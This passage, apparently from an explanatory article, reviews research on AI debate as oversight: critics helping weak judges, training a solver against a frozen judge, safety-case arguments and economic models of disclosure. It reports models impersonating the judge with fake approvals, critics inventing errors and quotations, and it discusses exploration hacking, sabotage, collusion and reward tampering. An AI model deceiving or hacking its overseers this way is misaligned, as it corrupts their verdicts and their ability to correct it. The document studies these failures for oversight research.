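The debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, but a critic helped the judge in only three. In those three, the critic labelled solutions more accurately than the judge could from the solution alone. In the other two, the gpt-oss critic was slightly less accurate than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points more accurate.

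Elasky and colleagues add a second condition, that the judge must verify the critic's objection rather than just summarise it. One programming problem asked for a tree (a branching diagram with a single root) with n nodes, whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The total is smallest when every other node is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then contains n nodes and each of the other subtrees contains one, so the total is n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1. The proposer's program ruled out only totals below n.

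Without a critic, the judge retraced the problem's sample cases, found nothing wrong and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the total for a tree of n nodes can't be less than 2n − 1. The judge rederived this minimum itself, then tried a tree of three nodes with a requested total of 3. The smallest possible total for that tree is 5, but the program had accepted the request, so the judge rejected the program without having to solve the original problem.

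In another problem, the program should have printed 1 for n = 0 but printed 4. The critic correctly reported that the program failed on this input, but misreported the output as 0. Tracing a few lines of the program would have confirmed the failure. Instead, the gpt-oss-20B judge wrote that the program had a special rule for n = 0, although it had none, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

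To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether judges did their own checking before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. The three judges that gained from debate checked at least 91% of the time when a critic took part. No person verified these labels, so the size of the contrast is more reliable than the exact rates.

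Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic. Their scores were within three points of the critic's, as they would be if the judges had copied it. In the June update to their post, Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, so it corrected less than half of the critic's mistakes. They think the judges were probably "just rubber stamping". That seems too strong, since a judge that always copied the critic would score 1 and 0. The critic's mistakes also tend to fall on harder questions, which may explain part of the gap.

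Visible effort doesn't prove that a judge decided independently either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave judges a cue about what an authority or an earlier judge had decided, and found that frontier models put in more effort but still deferred. Even a hedged remark from no particular authority reversed about 10% of correct verdicts.

### Olympiad mathematics

The June update added three pairings on more than 700 hard mathematics problems. The judge again had to decide whether the proposer's final answer was correct.

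| Debaters and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy, for a total of five successes out of eight. But the gpt-oss result is a weak success, because its judge did just as well when given only the answer, so the critic had only offset the harm done by the proposer's defence. The smallest judge did worse with a full debate than with no speeches.

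Mathematics is also an awkward test of whether a judge can use an objection, because a critic can find a real error in the reasoning even when the answer is correct. In an earlier version of the post, Elasky and colleagues argued against using mathematics because the models often reached a right answer through nonsensical steps. They suggested marking each step of a solution separately instead.

### How good the judge has to be

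More argument can change a judge's verdicts without improving them, and this is clearest with the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B. On the code problems, adding rebuttals to the critic's first message led it to approve 104 solutions it had rejected and reject 28 it had approved, but its error rate changed by just 0.2 percentage points. Gemma 7B had gained as little from the 2024 debates.

An earlier study with weak models was more discouraging. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in one. In nearly every case, showing the judge only the proposed solutions worked at least as well as adding speeches. They concluded that "the bottleneck is judge capability, not information provision".

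However, some of the apparent errors came from the programming test. The May paper flags problems in 57% of the test's 1,140 tasks. For example, one task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge approved them. The test required nine, so the experiment counted the judge's reasonable verdict as a mistake.

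General ability doesn't predict which judges benefit. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the logic puzzles, but a critic helped it a lot, because checking a specific objection to a grid is easier than finding the rule. The gpt-oss-20B judge was already good at assessing code, so its critic's judgement was no better than its own. Model judges also varied in Carro and colleagues' science debates, where GPT-5.2 benefited and Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

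A strong judge may also need little help from a critic. Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pairing's transcripts to Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, but the debate score hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Once a competent judge had the critic's assessment, its own ability made little difference. A critic is most useful to a judge that can't find a flaw on its own but can confirm one that is pointed out.

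Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. In both failures, the critic lacked an advantage and the judge stopped checking, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. Each judge also came from the same model family as its critic and may have tended to miss the same errors.

They recommend measuring both conditions on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on debate for a new kind of task. They eventually want to supervise research proposals and long experimental plans, for which reliable answers are hard to get. A developer might have to measure the critic and the judge on easier questions and assume that they behave the same way on the hard ones.

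## Training a model on the weak judge's verdicts

Irving and colleagues proposed training the debaters by using each verdict as a reward, whereas the verdicts in the tests on code and logic puzzles did not change the debaters.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In outline, training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The judge gives a verdict on each.
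3. Training adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely.
4. The adjusted model answers the next question.

In a single verdict, the judge can only choose among the answers it is given, but training on repeated verdicts changes which answers the model produces next. Suppose a model double-checks its final sum in one solution out of 10,000, and each update raises the odds of double-checking by 1%. After 1,000 updates, the model double-checks in about two thirds of its solutions, although the judge never suggested it.

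The judge doesn't have to be very reliable for this training to work. Suppose double-checked solutions win 60% of verdicts and other solutions win 50%. One verdict is weak evidence about whether double-checking is better, but over 1,000 verdicts on each kind, double-checked solutions win about 100 more, which is a much bigger difference than chance would normally produce.

The same arithmetic applies when a model says it double-checked a solution but didn't. If solutions with that claim win 60% of verdicts, training will make the claim more common just as quickly. Judge hacking develops this way even if the model had no plan to deceive anyone.

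Arnesen and colleagues obtained an early positive result in 2024 by training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to debate copies of itself about stories the judge hadn't read. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points during training. Training a consultant, which argues without an opponent, brought no such gain.

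The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they had before training, while the consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves. The debaters' success carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, much more consistently than the consultants' did. This suggests the consultants had partly learned the weaknesses of one particular judge. But the experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend, so training could improve only the arguments.

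### A critic that trains alongside the solver

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which the model chose its own answers. A single model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played two roles, Alice and Bob, and learned from both. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, and Bob critiqued her solution. The judge then decided whether Alice's final answer was correct.

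The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a less capable model that the experimenters kept frozen. It could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. Alice began slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each debate. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues trained two other versions of Alice for comparison, one without a critic and one with the true answers as the reward. Otherwise, they used the true answers only to measure progress.

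Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less and less reliable. Kenton and colleagues measured this reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. The coefficient is

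(70 × 20 − 5 × 5) / √(75 × 75 × 25 × 25) ≈ 0.73

where 70 and 20 are the right approvals and right rejections, and the two 5s are the wrong ones. If Alice then learns to get 20 of the 25 wrong solutions approved, the coefficient falls to 0.19. Her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.90, although she solves no more problems than before.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Her peak accuracy on problems withheld from training was also a little higher.

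| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The gain is only about two percentage points, and its share of the gap is uncertain because the figure for true answers comes from a single training run. If that figure were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same gain would be 66% of the gap.

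The more useful result is that accuracy didn't fall after its peak. Developers would use this method on tasks without an answer key, so they couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked. They would see only the reward, and without a critic the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

### What the solver learned to write

In one of the problems, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile in order during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters.

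While training without a critic, Alice assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 first after lunch, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type some older letters before it arrives. The correct count is 704. After her solution, Alice added made-up comments in which Bob and the judge approved it, then wrote "Easy win." The judge accepted her answer of 128.

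By 30% of the way through training, Alice was impersonating the judge or Bob in about 90% of her solutions, and by 60% she was doing so in nearly all of them. She also used authoritative language and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

When Alice trained with a critic, she still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem, but she didn't develop the impersonation habit. Bob could also point out actual mistakes. In one debate, Alice's answer required a cubic equation to have three positive solutions. Bob explained in under 100 words that it had only one real solution, and the judge rejected her answer.

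Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why accuracy peaked higher with a critic. They suggest that a judge who stays reliable lets Alice keep learning mathematics for longer before she turns to persuasion. Other changes to the judge's task didn't have this effect. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, Alice learned to hack the judge faster than before. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

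### Limits on the critic

Bob received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, even if the answer was right. Under his standard instructions, he was to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but the reward overrode the instructions, and by the end he rarely conceded.

In their post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob may lie. They keep only Alice's first answer once training is over, so Bob's honesty matters only if it affects her. In this plan, people would design the rules, audit the results and revise the rules where necessary, but would not judge individual debates.

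But Bob can also ruin the training. In early runs, his critiques grew longer, and because the judge favoured length, he won on almost every problem and Alice's accuracy collapsed. If she loses whatever she writes, all her solutions get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the correct ones.

The experimenters therefore limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised him for going over. The limit prevented the collapse, but it could also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters.

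Even a well-informed Bob had trouble convincing the judge. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the experimenters trained him on true answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy for him to learn from.

It is unclear how much of the benefit depends on training the critic. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, an untrained critic was no better than no critic. But Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic helped on code problems. Its experiment imitated training by generating many solutions to each problem and selecting those the judge scored highest. Without a critic, this made the selected solutions less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic prevented the decline, and using the most damaging critiques instead made almost no further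 difference.

One possible reason is that selection works on one problem at a time, so it can't spread a trick that works on every problem. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks spread easily in training. When they used only 20% of their training problems, the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. A fixed critic might handle one selected solution but fail against a solver that has had thousands of attempts to learn its weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments and couldn't rule out small benefits from a better critic.

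### A weaker judge and models told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Alice hacked this judge sooner. A critic slowed the decline, and letting Alice reply to the critique slowed it further, so that her accuracy nearly matched what she achieved with the normal judge and a critic alone. Her reply had made no difference with the normal judge, which had remained reliable without it.

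The debates were not very enlightening. Bob made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice answered with accusations in bold and capitals. The judge still paid closer attention to the mathematics when it saw Alice's reply, so a debate can improve the reward without being a good example of reasoning.

In another test, the experimenters told Alice to give convincing wrong answers. Alice complied at first, and some answers revealed the instruction by including the words "supposed to give a wrong answer". Alice learned to ignore the instruction during training, probably because correct solutions were easier to defend than false ones. Accuracy then peaked at about the same level as in the ordinary runs.

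The recovery also happened without a critic, so it came from the reward and not specifically from debate. But the judge again stayed reliable for longer with a critic. When the experimenters told Bob to mislead the weakened judge as well, he kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept accepting them. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary Bob.

Misalignment that comes from a prompt is mild, because a model can learn to disregard the prompt. Kenton and colleagues didn't test a model that had already learned to deceive, or two debaters that cooperate against the judge.

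### Better answers from a less reliable judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one on Qwen models, which had a different outcome. The solver's accuracy rose during debate training, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with harsh, unfounded criticism. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first said that a solution appeared correct and then attacked it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

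The solver's accuracy can still rise in these conditions, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to exploit it, the judge approves 40% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 90% of the solver's answers are right, the judge's accuracy has fallen from 78% to about 46%. But the gap in approval rates between right and wrong answers has only shrunk from 40 percentage points to 35, so training still favors right answers almost as strongly.

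This differs from both the collapse Kenton and colleagues saw with an unrestricted Bob, who won almost every time, and the hacking they saw without a critic, where wrong answers gained approval. A critic who makes the judge too strict may do less damage to the solver than a solver who makes the judge too lenient, as long as right answers keep their advantage over wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to the tasks and models. The Qwen solver could already answer most of its problems, and they think this is why the other team limited the solver's reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Some of the solver's improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, which left room to improve at both solving and criticising.

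The limits on the critic probably mattered too. The Qwen critic could write several times as much as Bob, who was limited to 150 words, and it learned to hack the judge. Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar problem before they restricted Bob, so the two experiments agree more than their main results suggest. The judges, training methods and training lengths also differed, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

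### The judge's ability or the size of the gap

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Weakening the judge both lowers its own ability and widens the gap in ability between judge and solver, so their results with a weakened judge don't establish which one is the cause. This matters to developers because, if the gap is the cause, a judge that works today will become less reliable as the models it supervises improve.

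Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against several frozen judges. The task was school mathematics, and there was no critic. The smaller model began with 33% accuracy and had these results against three Qwen judges:

| Judge's parameters | Initially scored a right answer above a wrong one | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Solver's accuracy at step 150 |
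|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.0% | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 84.4% | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 88.5% | 16% → 47% | 33% |

Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers in the end, but training on their verdicts didn't help this model solve more problems. Using true answers as the reward didn't clearly help it either. The larger model gained about five percentage points from true answers, but no judge's verdicts produced a comparable gain.

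Wang measured how far training had fooled each judge with

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted at the start and F is the share it accepts later. If nothing changes, h is 0, and if the judge comes to accept every wrong answer, h is 1.

Wang compared the pace of hacking for the 0.5-billion model with its 3-billion judge and the 1.5-billion model with its 7-billion judge. With the 3-billion judge, h reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion judge. The 3-billion judge had the larger lead over its solver, both in size and in Wang's measure of skill, so if the lead set the pace, h should have taken at least as long to reach 0.5 with that judge.

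This is evidence against the gap being the main cause, but it isn't conclusive. Across all 12 combinations of solver and judge, training fooled the judge less deeply when the judge was more able to begin with (a correlation of −0.69), but Wang couldn't statistically separate the effect of ability from that of the gap. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, and it solved the problems about as well as the solver did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the case Kenton and colleagues had in mind, in which the solver is clearly more capable.

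A judge's size also predicted its resistance poorly. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, h levelled off at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. All of Wang's judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. This may explain why their solvers gained so little, while Alice improved at first even without a critic.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues mainly worry that the agent could sabotage the research, for example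 by reporting false results.

Their argument has four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play.
2. Debaters close to optimal play give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a fixed limit while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Debate training is meant to limit how often the agent is wrong, but the experiments are still far from the small error rate this argument requires. At its most accurate, the debate-trained Alice was wrong on about a quarter of new problems. Many of those errors probably happened because the problems are hard, since even training on true answers left 23% wrong.

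Buhl and colleagues also need the debaters to explore. A model might avoid a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it, which they call exploration hacking. For example, Bob could hold back a strong counterargument he doesn't want people to learn about. The rewards would then level off, and training would look complete.

One proposed test is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, Bob probably hasn't found any important weakness that she was hiding. Kenton and colleagues compared earlier and later versions of their debaters and found little clear improvement after about 40% of training. But that comparison can't reveal a strategy that no version used. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee enough exploration.

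The argument also needs a solution to obfuscated arguments. For this, the sketch relies on prover–estimator debate, which works only for stable arguments. Guan and Hou tried and failed to train small models to play it well.

Finally, the human judgements behind the verdicts must be free of large systematic errors. UK AISI (the UK's AI Security Institute) explains in its post about the sketch that random errors should average out over training but systematic errors won't. In the sketch, a model imitates human judges, so developers would have to show that people have no large biases on the relevant questions and that the model adds none of its own. The sketch excludes questions about values, partly because people may be less biased about technical research. UK AISI still expects this requirement to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

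### Why single errors must be tolerable

Even if all of this holds, the agent will sometimes be wrong, and nobody will know in advance when. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can do only a little damage.

Let L be the most that a single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions the agent makes before developers retrain it. The setting is low-stakes if L × k is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a fully aligned system, grows at most in proportion to

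L × k × √T

Four times as many decisions would double this limit on the total loss and halve the limit on the average loss per decision. Retraining can therefore make up for occasional errors over time, but only if no single error is disastrous.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in one session, and each has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance of sabotage is 63% if it takes only one harmful action, but about one in ten million if it takes ten.

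The errors in this example may well not be independent. An agent with harmful goals might save its errors for a single session, or make them only where the judge can't detect them. The sketch therefore assumes the worst about every error. Developers would reset the datacentre to stop errors from building up across sessions, and use a paper only if it passed several separate debates. Repeating the debate would do little to protect against a false claim that the judge reliably believes.

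In a high-stakes setting, one error can do irreversible damage before anyone retrains the model. Developers would then need evidence that an agent that behaves well in training will also behave well in use. UK AISI suggests debating many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, which could catch some errors, but it doesn't expect this to be enough by itself.

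## Whether choosing the winner steers the outcome or ratifies it

The judges in all eight cases picked a winner without writing an answer themselves. In some cases, the debaters would have answered differently for a judge with a different standard, while in others the possible answers existed before the judge was involved.

| Case | What the judge checked | Who supplied the options | What the verdict changed | What would happen with another judge |
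|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting primes | Whether one number is prime | Alice | The total that perfect debaters open with | A judge who tests for squares would get the number of squares |
| Physics arguments with a hidden flaw | Small claims that did not expose the flaw | The team running the debates | Which answer won, depending on the default for unresolved arguments | The opposite default could reverse the winner but would be no more reliable |
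| Debaters with limited computation | One step or one small claim | Alice | The debaters' rewards for honest answers | An honest Alice would adjust every step that the new judge would see differently |
| Fragile arguments | One question, which Bob picked at random | Alice | Whether her answer survived many debates | A new standard could change her honest answer, but fragile arguments would still need many checks |
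| Unread stories | Which answer fitted the quotations | A reading test | One decision about one question | Stronger model judges chose correctly more often |
| Judges with wrong beliefs | Which of two accounts to believe | The researchers | One judge's opinion | Judges with the right general belief ended 26 points more accurate |
| Code and logic | A solution and a critic's objection | The proposer | The label on a finished solution | A stronger judge did hardly any better once it had the critic's assessment |
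| Training on verdicts | The final answer to a mathematics problem | Alice | The answers she wrote next | Alice hacked a weaker judge sooner |

In the experiments on stories, beliefs and code, the verdict could only choose between answers that already existed. The judge's standard has more influence in the theorems, but they assume debaters who play very well. Training is the only experimental setting where verdicts could change the answers offered.

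Changing the judge can also change the outcome without steering it. When Alice trained without a critic, she learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses by writing fake approvals into her solutions, which nobody intended. With a judge that had different weaknesses, she might have learned other tricks, but nobody would have intended those either.

### Answers that never reach a vote

Suppose a school can afford to replace its boiler, repair its roof or seal its windows, but only one of these. Alice and Bob each recommend one, and the judge picks the winner. A judge who wants to save energy ranks the boiler first, the windows second and the roof last. If either debater recommends the windows or the roof, the other can win by recommending the boiler. Both therefore recommend the boiler, and the judge has to choose between two identical answers.

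At that point the verdict makes no difference to the school. The debaters have already ruled out the windows and the roof because of how they expect the judge to decide, although the judge never compared either one with another option. If the judge cares about safety instead, both debaters recommend the roof.

| Judge's standard | Judge's ranking | Recommendation if both debaters know all three repairs | Recommendation if neither has thought of the roof |
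|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved | Boiler, windows, roof | Boiler | Boiler |
| Safety | Roof, boiler, windows | Roof | Boiler |
| Lowest cost | Windows, roof, boiler | Windows | Windows |

The last column shows how the judge can lose control. If neither debater has thought of the roof, the school gets a new boiler whether the judge picks by energy or by safety. The judge still has some control, since switching to cost would produce the windows, but no standard can produce the roof.

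One informed debater is enough to restore the judge's control. If only Alice knows about the roof, she recommends repairing it to the safety-minded judge and wins. The same holds for a thousand possible repairs, as long as the judge can rank any two of them. Irving and colleagues contrast this with amplification, a related method in which a person combines a model's answers to smaller questions. Comparing a thousand options two at a time through amplification takes about ten levels of questions, whereas a debate needs only two opening answers.

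The judge's rankings also have to be consistent, which is harder for a jury than for one person. Suppose three jurors each use a different standard from the table and decide by majority vote. They prefer the roof to the boiler by two votes to one, the boiler to the windows by two to one, and the windows to the roof by two to one. Whatever Alice recommends, a majority prefers another repair. If both debaters have to answer at once, each one's best strategy is to pick a repair at random. Chance then decides which repair the school makes, even though every juror has a clear ranking.

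### When rivals inform an ignorant judge

A judge who has never seen the school may not know which repair is safest. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied whether a decision-maker in this position can learn enough from people who each want to influence the decision. In their analysis, these people provide verifiable information, so the danger is that they leave something out.

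A decision-maker who is well informed and thinks strategically may not need rival parties to bring out the facts. If a restaurant doesn't display its hygiene rating, a diner who knows that every restaurant has one can assume the rating is bad. A weak judge often can't draw such conclusions because it doesn't know what a debater could have shown.

Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate Milgrom and Roberts's condition for full disclosure, which is that whatever the truth is, at least one party must want the decision-maker to know it. A zero-sum debate comes close to meeting this condition by design. If a survey shows that the roof is about to fall in, the debater who recommended fixing the roof wants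 the judge to see it.

This supports the view that even an ignorant judge can sometimes steer the outcome. Competition alone isn't generally enough for a poorly informed or unsophisticated decision-maker to decide well. It works when the parties' interests conflict strongly enough, or when the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare. Otherwise, the decision-maker needs sophisticated scepticism as well as competition.

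The information also has to be hard to fake. Vaccari (2023) points out that a decision-maker can rely on well-informed rivals when misreporting takes too much effort or risk to be worthwhile, but that people can often misreport with reasonable effort or risk. This fits the experiments. Judges did better in the debates about unread stories, where software checked the quotations, than in the science debates run by Carro and colleagues, where nothing did, although the tasks also differed.

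### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

A judge can control the answer completely and still get a wrong one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows this with a model in which debaters can only reveal true facts. Each debater states a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a claim is true. The debaters then take turns revealing N facts each. The judge updates correctly on every fact but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to reveal.

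A debater's score depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer. If Alice says 80%, Bob says 30%, and the judge ends at 80%, Alice gains 0.5 and Bob loses 0.5. Both debaters therefore try to predict the judge's final belief.

Suppose they are arguing about whether a used car will last another year, and the judge starts at even odds. Two facts favour the car, and each multiplies the odds by 4. Ten small faults count against it, and each halves the odds. All the facts are independent pieces of evidence. If each debater can reveal two facts, the final odds are

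4 × 4 × ½ × ½ = 4 to 1

or 80%. If each can reveal ten, all the evidence comes out, and the odds are

4² × (½)¹⁰ = 1 to 64

or about 1.5%. Perfect debaters facing the impatient judge will both open with 80%, even though they know that the car is probably finished. Anyone who opened with 1.5% would lose.

A more suspicious judge could notice the problem. If debaters reveal their strongest evidence first, no remaining fact on either side can be stronger than the last one that side revealed. A judge who knows that there are 12 relevant facts and has seen four can therefore work out the lowest and highest possible probabilities. The probability is 1.5% if the other eight facts all count against the car and above 99.99% if they all favour it, so the judge can tell that the debate has settled almost nothing.

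In this model, telling the truth is the best strategy whenever the answer depends on no more than N facts, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With just one more relevant fact, the answer can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which short debates do especially badly:

- **Claims that need every part to be true.** Suppose a plan is safe only if ten conditions all hold, and the judge thinks each is as likely to hold as not. If all ten hold but the honest debater has time to show only five, the judge still gives the plan a 1 in 32 chance of being safe. The opponent only has to avoid helping.
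- **Questions that any new fact can reverse.** Whether a light is on depends on whether people have pressed its switch an odd or even number of times. If the judge thinks presses are rare, each newly revealed press moves the judge from near-certainty that the light is on to near-certainty that it is off, or back again.
- **Questions with many possible distractions.** A debater raises an unlikely problem, and the opponent has to spend a turn showing that an equally unlikely solution exists. If the solution takes three facts to explain, one turn of stalling costs the honest side three.

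They also offer a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If reversing the speaking order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Suppose perfect play takes the judge to 30% in one order and 70% in the other. Any answer between those figures is optimal, so at least one answer that perfect debaters could give is wrong by 20 percentage points or more.

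When a judge has little patience or poor starting beliefs, more skilled debaters are better at predicting that judge, but they don't necessarily produce better answers.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

Economists have studied a similar problem inside companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control of it. The board may in turn follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

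In their model, a boss and an employee can carry out one of several projects or none. Both try to learn what the projects are worth. A boss who succeeds picks her own favourite. If only the employee succeeds, he proposes his favourite, and the boss approves it. This is sensible as long as their interests overlap enough, because some of the other projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which. Her expected benefit is

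E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort

where E and e are the chances that the boss and the employee become informed, B is the value of her favourite project, and α is the share of that value she can expect from his.

Suppose E is 10%, e is 90%, B is 100 and α is 0.6. The employee's choice goes ahead 81% of the time and the boss's own choice only 10%. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough to act. Before costs, the boss's expected benefit is 58.6. Doubling her chance of becoming informed raises it to 63.2, if the employee's effort doesn't change. Raising α to 0.9 instead raises it to 82.9. In this example, the boss gains more from an employee with better aims than from doubling her own chance of becoming informed.

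A weak judge can be in much the same position. In the code debates, a judge that couldn't assess a program had good reason to follow a critic that could. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency give the better-informed party more control. For example, outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to accept the thesis. A debate judge also arrives late, after the debaters have chosen their answers. The judge has less formal authority than the boss, who could choose a project the employee never proposed.

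The debaters also control how the debate reaches its verdict. In the theoretical protocols, Alice divides up the argument, and in most of them she or Bob chooses which part to pursue. Holland and colleagues showed that this lets a debater pursue a second aim even when the verdict is correct. In the school debate, Alice might truthfully recommend the roof but choose the photographs that make the head teacher look most negligent. The judge would pick the right repair but also form an opinion of the head teacher, which was not part of the question.

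The comparison with companies leaves out two features of debate. The employee has no rival who gains by exposing a bad proposal. He also earns a fixed wage in the basic model, because Aghion and Tirole assume for simplicity that he doesn't respond to financial incentives, whereas debate training rewards debaters based on the verdict. The model therefore fits a judge who settles one question better than it fits a developer who uses thousands of verdicts to change what the debaters propose.

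### Copies that collude or share a blind spot

The argument for steering depends on the debaters competing, but developers often make both from one model, as Kenton and colleagues did. Two copies might collude to mislead the judge, or they might have the same gaps in knowledge.

The main defence against collusion is the zero-sum reward. Suppose Alice and Bob both know that the safety-minded judge would prefer the roof, but they agree to recommend the boiler. Each then wins half the time, but either could win every time by recommending the roof instead. Irving and colleagues argue that remembering past debates doesn't change optimal play, because treating each debate as a separate game does at least as well.

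Aköz and Samsonov (2025) model agreements between informed parties as bargains whose terms depend on what happens if the parties fail to agree. For example, opposition parties that can't coordinate against the incumbent may attack each other too. In a zero-sum debate, the two sides have nothing to bargain over, because any deal that is better than competing for one side is worse for the other.

This protection disappears if both debaters can do well. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both when both seem honest, and concluded that this would probably make matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, so both debaters could win by telling lies that are consistent with each other. The same could happen if a developer trained models in the format that Elasky and colleagues used for code, where the proposer and the critic can both win. Rewarding both whenever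 the judge approved a solution would give the critic a reason to keep quiet about any flaws.

A powerful debater might also hack the software so that both sides win forever. Irving and colleagues reply that the other debater could win by reporting the attempt. They remain uneasy because it isn't clear whether debate would correct a sudden, large betrayal or whether the system would be safe only if the debaters had stayed honest throughout training.

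Rewarding debaters for beating each other doesn't help when neither has thought of the best answer. Suppose each debater misses the best answer on 10% of questions. Both miss it on 1% of questions if their misses are independent, but on 10% if they are copies that miss the same ones. When both miss it, no judge can tell from the debate that it is missing.

Copies have the advantage of being evenly matched. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns, meaning the numbers the network computed as it worked. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. But seeing activations can't reveal an answer that neither copy has thought of. Two different models might each think of answers the other misses, but they might also be unevenly matched.

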